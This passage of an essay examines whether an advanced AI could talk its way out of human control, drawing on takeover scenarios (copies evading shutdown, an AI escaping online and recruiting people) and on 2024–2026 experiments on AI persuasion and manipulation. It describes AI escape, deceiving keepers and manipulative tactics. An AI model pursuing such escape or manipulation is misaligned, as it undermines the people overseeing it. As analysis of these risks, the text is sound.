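Some later writers dropped the assumption that the machine has to be extraordinarily clever. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that machines of roughly human ability could be enough to defeat humanity. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

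Those copies could earn money, do research, break into computers, recruit human allies and set up their own equipment where people could not easily switch it off. None would need to be more persuasive than a capable human. Karnofsky's scenario avoids the cat argument almost completely, because Cegłowski was attacking what a large gap in intelligence could achieve, and the scenario has no such gap. But it does require the copies to share a goal that people would oppose, work together on it and escape notice long enough to succeed.

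Yudkowsky has also moved somewhat away from the scenario of an AI confined to a text-only terminal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, tell a story about an AI that escapes onto the Internet, obtains money and gets people to do physical work for it. They do not claim to know how a real takeover would go, and a story with many steps is not evidence that each would succeed. But the AI in the story can look for people who will take a job, believe a lie or leave a computer unprotected, instead of having to win over one determined gatekeeper.

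### Limits on prediction

Some people who take superintelligence seriously doubt that it could control people precisely. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson pointed out that a superintelligence may have little room to outperform humans at a task, either because the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would be bad at it. They argued that chaos makes some predictions about human brains too hard even for a superintelligence.

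In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten they are worse than a guess based on the historical climate. If an error doubles every day, halving the initial measurement error adds only one day of useful prediction, and making it a thousand times smaller adds only about ten. Intelligence cannot remove the error completely, because no instrument is perfectly precise and quantum physics also limits precision.

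Heninger and Johnson reported that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but do not always do so. It is an open question whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny uncertainties into different decisions. They thought it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to "hack" a person and gain precise, long-term control.

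This is a better argument than the cat for doubting that a machine could take over any particular mind, because it gives a reason why more intelligence might not help. But it casts little doubt on whether a machine that can choose its targets could take over some minds. Heninger and Johnson noted that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. For example, a company that sends out 10,000 advertisements may be able to predict roughly how many people will reply without knowing which ones.

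Readers of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* also objected that acting on a system is different from forecasting it. A good pinball player cannot calculate the ball's path a minute ahead, but he can keep it in parts of the table where his next shot will work. Someone training a cat watches what it does and decides when to give it a treat, without predicting its neurons. An AI in conversation could likewise read each answer before choosing its next message.

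Steering of this kind depends on staying in contact. Another reader pointed out that a chaotic system stops doing what you wanted once you lose your connection to it. People can make themselves harder to steer, for instance by basing some decisions on random numbers that the machine cannot influence. Someone who, unlike Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, can end the conversation can also cut off the feedback the machine would need.

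## Experiments on AI persuasion, 2024 to 2026

Both sides have argued mostly from analogies, anecdotes and thought experiments. In recent years, researchers have also run large trials in which people state an opinion, talk by text with a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and then state their opinion again. None of these models was a superintelligence, but the results bear on whether machines already persuade better than people do and whether more capable machines persuade better than less capable ones.

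### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled humans. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a human or an AI, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

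A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic instead. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. An effect of 5 percentage points therefore means that people in the persuasion group ended up 5 points closer to the persuader's side than they would have after a neutral chat.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online survey workers to the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

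| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI shifted listeners about one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did. The debaters were coached for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the listener, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Their effect rose by only about 1 point, which could have been due to chance.

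A few individuals might be much more persuasive than average, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the coached debaters were counted twice. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The statistical method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, which makes an outstanding individual harder to spot. Without that adjustment, three people scored higher than the AI by a nominally significant margin, but about 16 would be expected to do so by chance. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians did not take part and might have done better.

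In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p.

These results support the moderate claim that a superintelligence would out-persuade people, since much weaker machines already do so in text. They give less support to the idea that it would win by finding a sentence no human could have thought of, because the AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it wrote. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the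 number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the effect. The number of accurate claims correlated less closely, and listeners were poor at noticing false ones. The AI may have persuaded people partly because they had no time to check what it wrote, and a cat is not vulnerable in this way.

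A tie with world-class debaters is still impressive for an AI working under a handicap. The limits were also somewhat artificial, because an AI outside the experiment would not have to write slowly. But the experiment also kept the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, as they could elsewhere.

When the researchers surveyed some of the participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared when participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the first. This fading matters if a machine needs lasting allies, but a short-lived effect is enough if it only needs someone to open a door.

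Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. So the AI failed to win over about half of those who had opposed a proposal, even though changing their minds required no sacrifice. This would be a serious obstacle for a machine that had to persuade one particular person, but not for one that could choose whom to approach.

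### Does persuasion grow with capability?

Larger models generally do better at other tasks, so researchers have tested whether they also persuade better. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models of very different sizes write short messages about American political issues. Each of 25,982 people then read a model's message, a human's message or nothing. Messages from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but with sharply diminishing returns, and the largest were barely more persuasive than models less than a tenth of their size.

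Smaller models seem to have been less persuasive because they sometimes wandered off topic or wrote incoherently. Once the researchers accounted for this, size no longer made a significant difference. The best models already wrote coherent, on-topic messages every time, so they could not improve in that respect. According to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, the best-fitting curve implied that models ten times larger than the leading ones would gain less than 1 point.

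A short message gives a persuader no chance to answer objections, so *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models. Persuasion also grew steadily with the amount of computation in a model's main training run, by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

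A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases, so the same trend would add:

3 × 1.59 = 4.77, or about 4.8 points

That is close to the AI's lead over elite debaters in the 2026 experiments. It would be a real improvement, but it would not make a persuader that often fails succeed nearly every time. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues far beyond the largest models in the study, and nobody knows whether it does.

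The figure also doesn't show how much persuasiveness increases with intelligence, because it measures the effect of computation. A better training method can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation, and a superintelligence might result more from new methods than from greater size.

The experiment shows how much methods matter. After the main training run, developers shape a model's behavior with further training, called post-training. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which probably used about the same computation but had different post-training, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in scale. The newer version also beat two models that were probably much larger. Among models post-trained by their developers, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relationship between scale and persuasion.

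They also trained a separate model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. Using these predictions raised the persuasive effect of a small model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching the older GPT-4o. A machine might therefore become much more persuasive by practising persuasion, without becoming more intelligent in general. This fits Bostrom's suggestion that an AI could build social skills it did not start with, although in this experiment the researchers made the improvement.

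The gains in persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive, but fact-checking rated about 13 percentage points fewer of its claims as accurate. When it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

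A more recent comparison also separates persuasion from general ability. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. They measured how many people took the persuader's side rather than how far opinions moved on a scale. On one immigration policy, the AI models raised support by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the AI had a whole conversation.

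Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments. xAI's Grok 4 was generally the least persuasive, even though it had scored roughly twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a very hard test of expert knowledge. This ranking suggests that a model's test scores are a poor guide to how well it persuades. Chen and colleagues concluded that recent gains in general capability had made models substantially more persuasive. That may be true of newer models as a group, since an earlier study had found no clear difference between an older model and campaign advertisements.

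The results also complicate the idea that facts are what persuade people. Instructing the models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20 percentage points to 11. GPT-5 was most persuasive when it could choose its own approach, which often included urging people to take some concrete action.

### Persuading without modelling the listener

Cegłowski doubted whether a vastly smarter mind could think enough like a human to model people. This doubt matters only if a persuader needs such a model. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a game to test whether one does. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want, and planning theory of mind is the ability to use that knowledge to choose what to say.

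In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target knows only some of the proposals' effects. Revealing two particular facts will win the target over, but revealing everything will push it towards a different proposal. A good persuader therefore learns what the target knows and wants before choosing what to reveal. The persuader could see this information from the start in only half of the games.

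The first target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 model could use information about the program's knowledge and preferences but was bad at obtaining it. When this information was visible, o3 persuaded the program 65% of the time and human persuaders did so 22% of the time. When it was hidden, o3 succeeded 6% of the time, no better than chance, and humans succeeded 29% of the time.

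The researchers then replaced the program with people, who acted as if they held assigned preferences. With the information hidden, o3 now succeeded in 51% of games, compared with 34% for human persuaders, a difference that could have been chance. It asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game. The same messages would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. In a third experiment, the targets used their own preferences, and o3 again did about as well as humans when these were hidden (43% against 37%). It did much better when they were visible (94% against 54%), but o3 played only 18 of those games.

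So a persuader can succeed with people without working out what is in their minds. People were easier to persuade this way than the program was, because they volunteered information and sometimes agreed to an option that suited both sides. Some of these successes therefore benefited the target too. The program was more like the cat than the people were, because it ignored everything except the right facts.

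Knowing more about the listener also helped little in the large 2025 trial. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's own explanation of their views, and trained others on details such as age, politics and party. This personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. A superintelligence might make far better use of such information, but the success of current models does not come from a deep understanding of each person.

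This weakens Cegłowski's doubt as a reason to feel safe, although o3 is not the alien mind he imagined. The model learned from human writing, which contains many examples of people persuading one another. A mind that had never seen such examples might be as helpless as Hawking was with his cat, but the AI systems that companies are building do learn from human writing.

o3's failure is also unlikely to be permanent. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could give characters in a simulated building particular beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For instance, a model could make Liam wrongly believe that a key is in the kitchen by letting him see it there, sending him out and then moving it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants,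 though its performance varied more from one setting to another. The task was easier than Moore's game in one respect, because the model controlled what the characters saw and did not have to question them to discover hidden preferences.

### Requests that cost something

People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey. Persuading them to act against their own self-interest is a more relevant test for Bostrom's scenario, in which the machine's keepers have a great deal to lose. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at this, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

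Some experiments come close to testing the argument. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. A partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human partners earned money for persuading, and the quiz takers knew their partner might be unhelpful.

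People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell 15 percentage points to 55%, not much better than guessing. Human persuaders lowered it by about 8 points. Participants therefore lost money by listening to the AI, although they still rejected its wrong answers more than half the time.

Quiz takers also learned from experience with Claude, whose lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about 1 point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently seen through one of its false arguments, they followed its advice less often, but they did not react this way to human persuaders. This learning helps people who deal with the same AI repeatedly, if they can find out when it has misled them.

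In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), mainly at Google DeepMind, studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India who either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards. In the finance experiments, people who talked to the AI were more likely to stake a small bonus on an investment strategy than those who read the cards. In the policy and health experiments, the AI made no significant difference to whether people gave up money for a campaign group or a food supplement.

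Some participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and fear. On policy, it used these tactics in 30% of its replies, compared with 9% for the version with only a hidden goal, but it was no better at changing people's minds. A smaller trial with 233 people, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), found that manipulative AI agents shifted people's preferences towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions more than a neutral agent did.

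None of these three trials settles Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because none compared AI with trained human persuaders. The donation experiment made that comparison, and the AI won easily. But many people are glad to give part of a £1 bonus to children in need, so it is hard to call the donation a decision against their own interests, even though they lose money. The canvassers also worked alone, without the teams and tools that the prediction allows.

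The quiz takers thought they were picking the right answer, so they did not knowingly choose to lose money. An AI could succeed in the same way by misleading its keepers about the danger. Yudkowsky's strong claim, however, covers persuading someone who fully understands the danger and has resolved to refuse, and no controlled trial has tested that.

The volunteers in these trials were easier to reach than such a person. They had agreed to take part, were paid, and usually stayed for the whole conversation, when many people in ordinary life would close the window. Researchers also cannot ethically persuade participants to seriously harm themselves, so their experiments are limited to small sums, invented products and opinions that people can change back afterwards.
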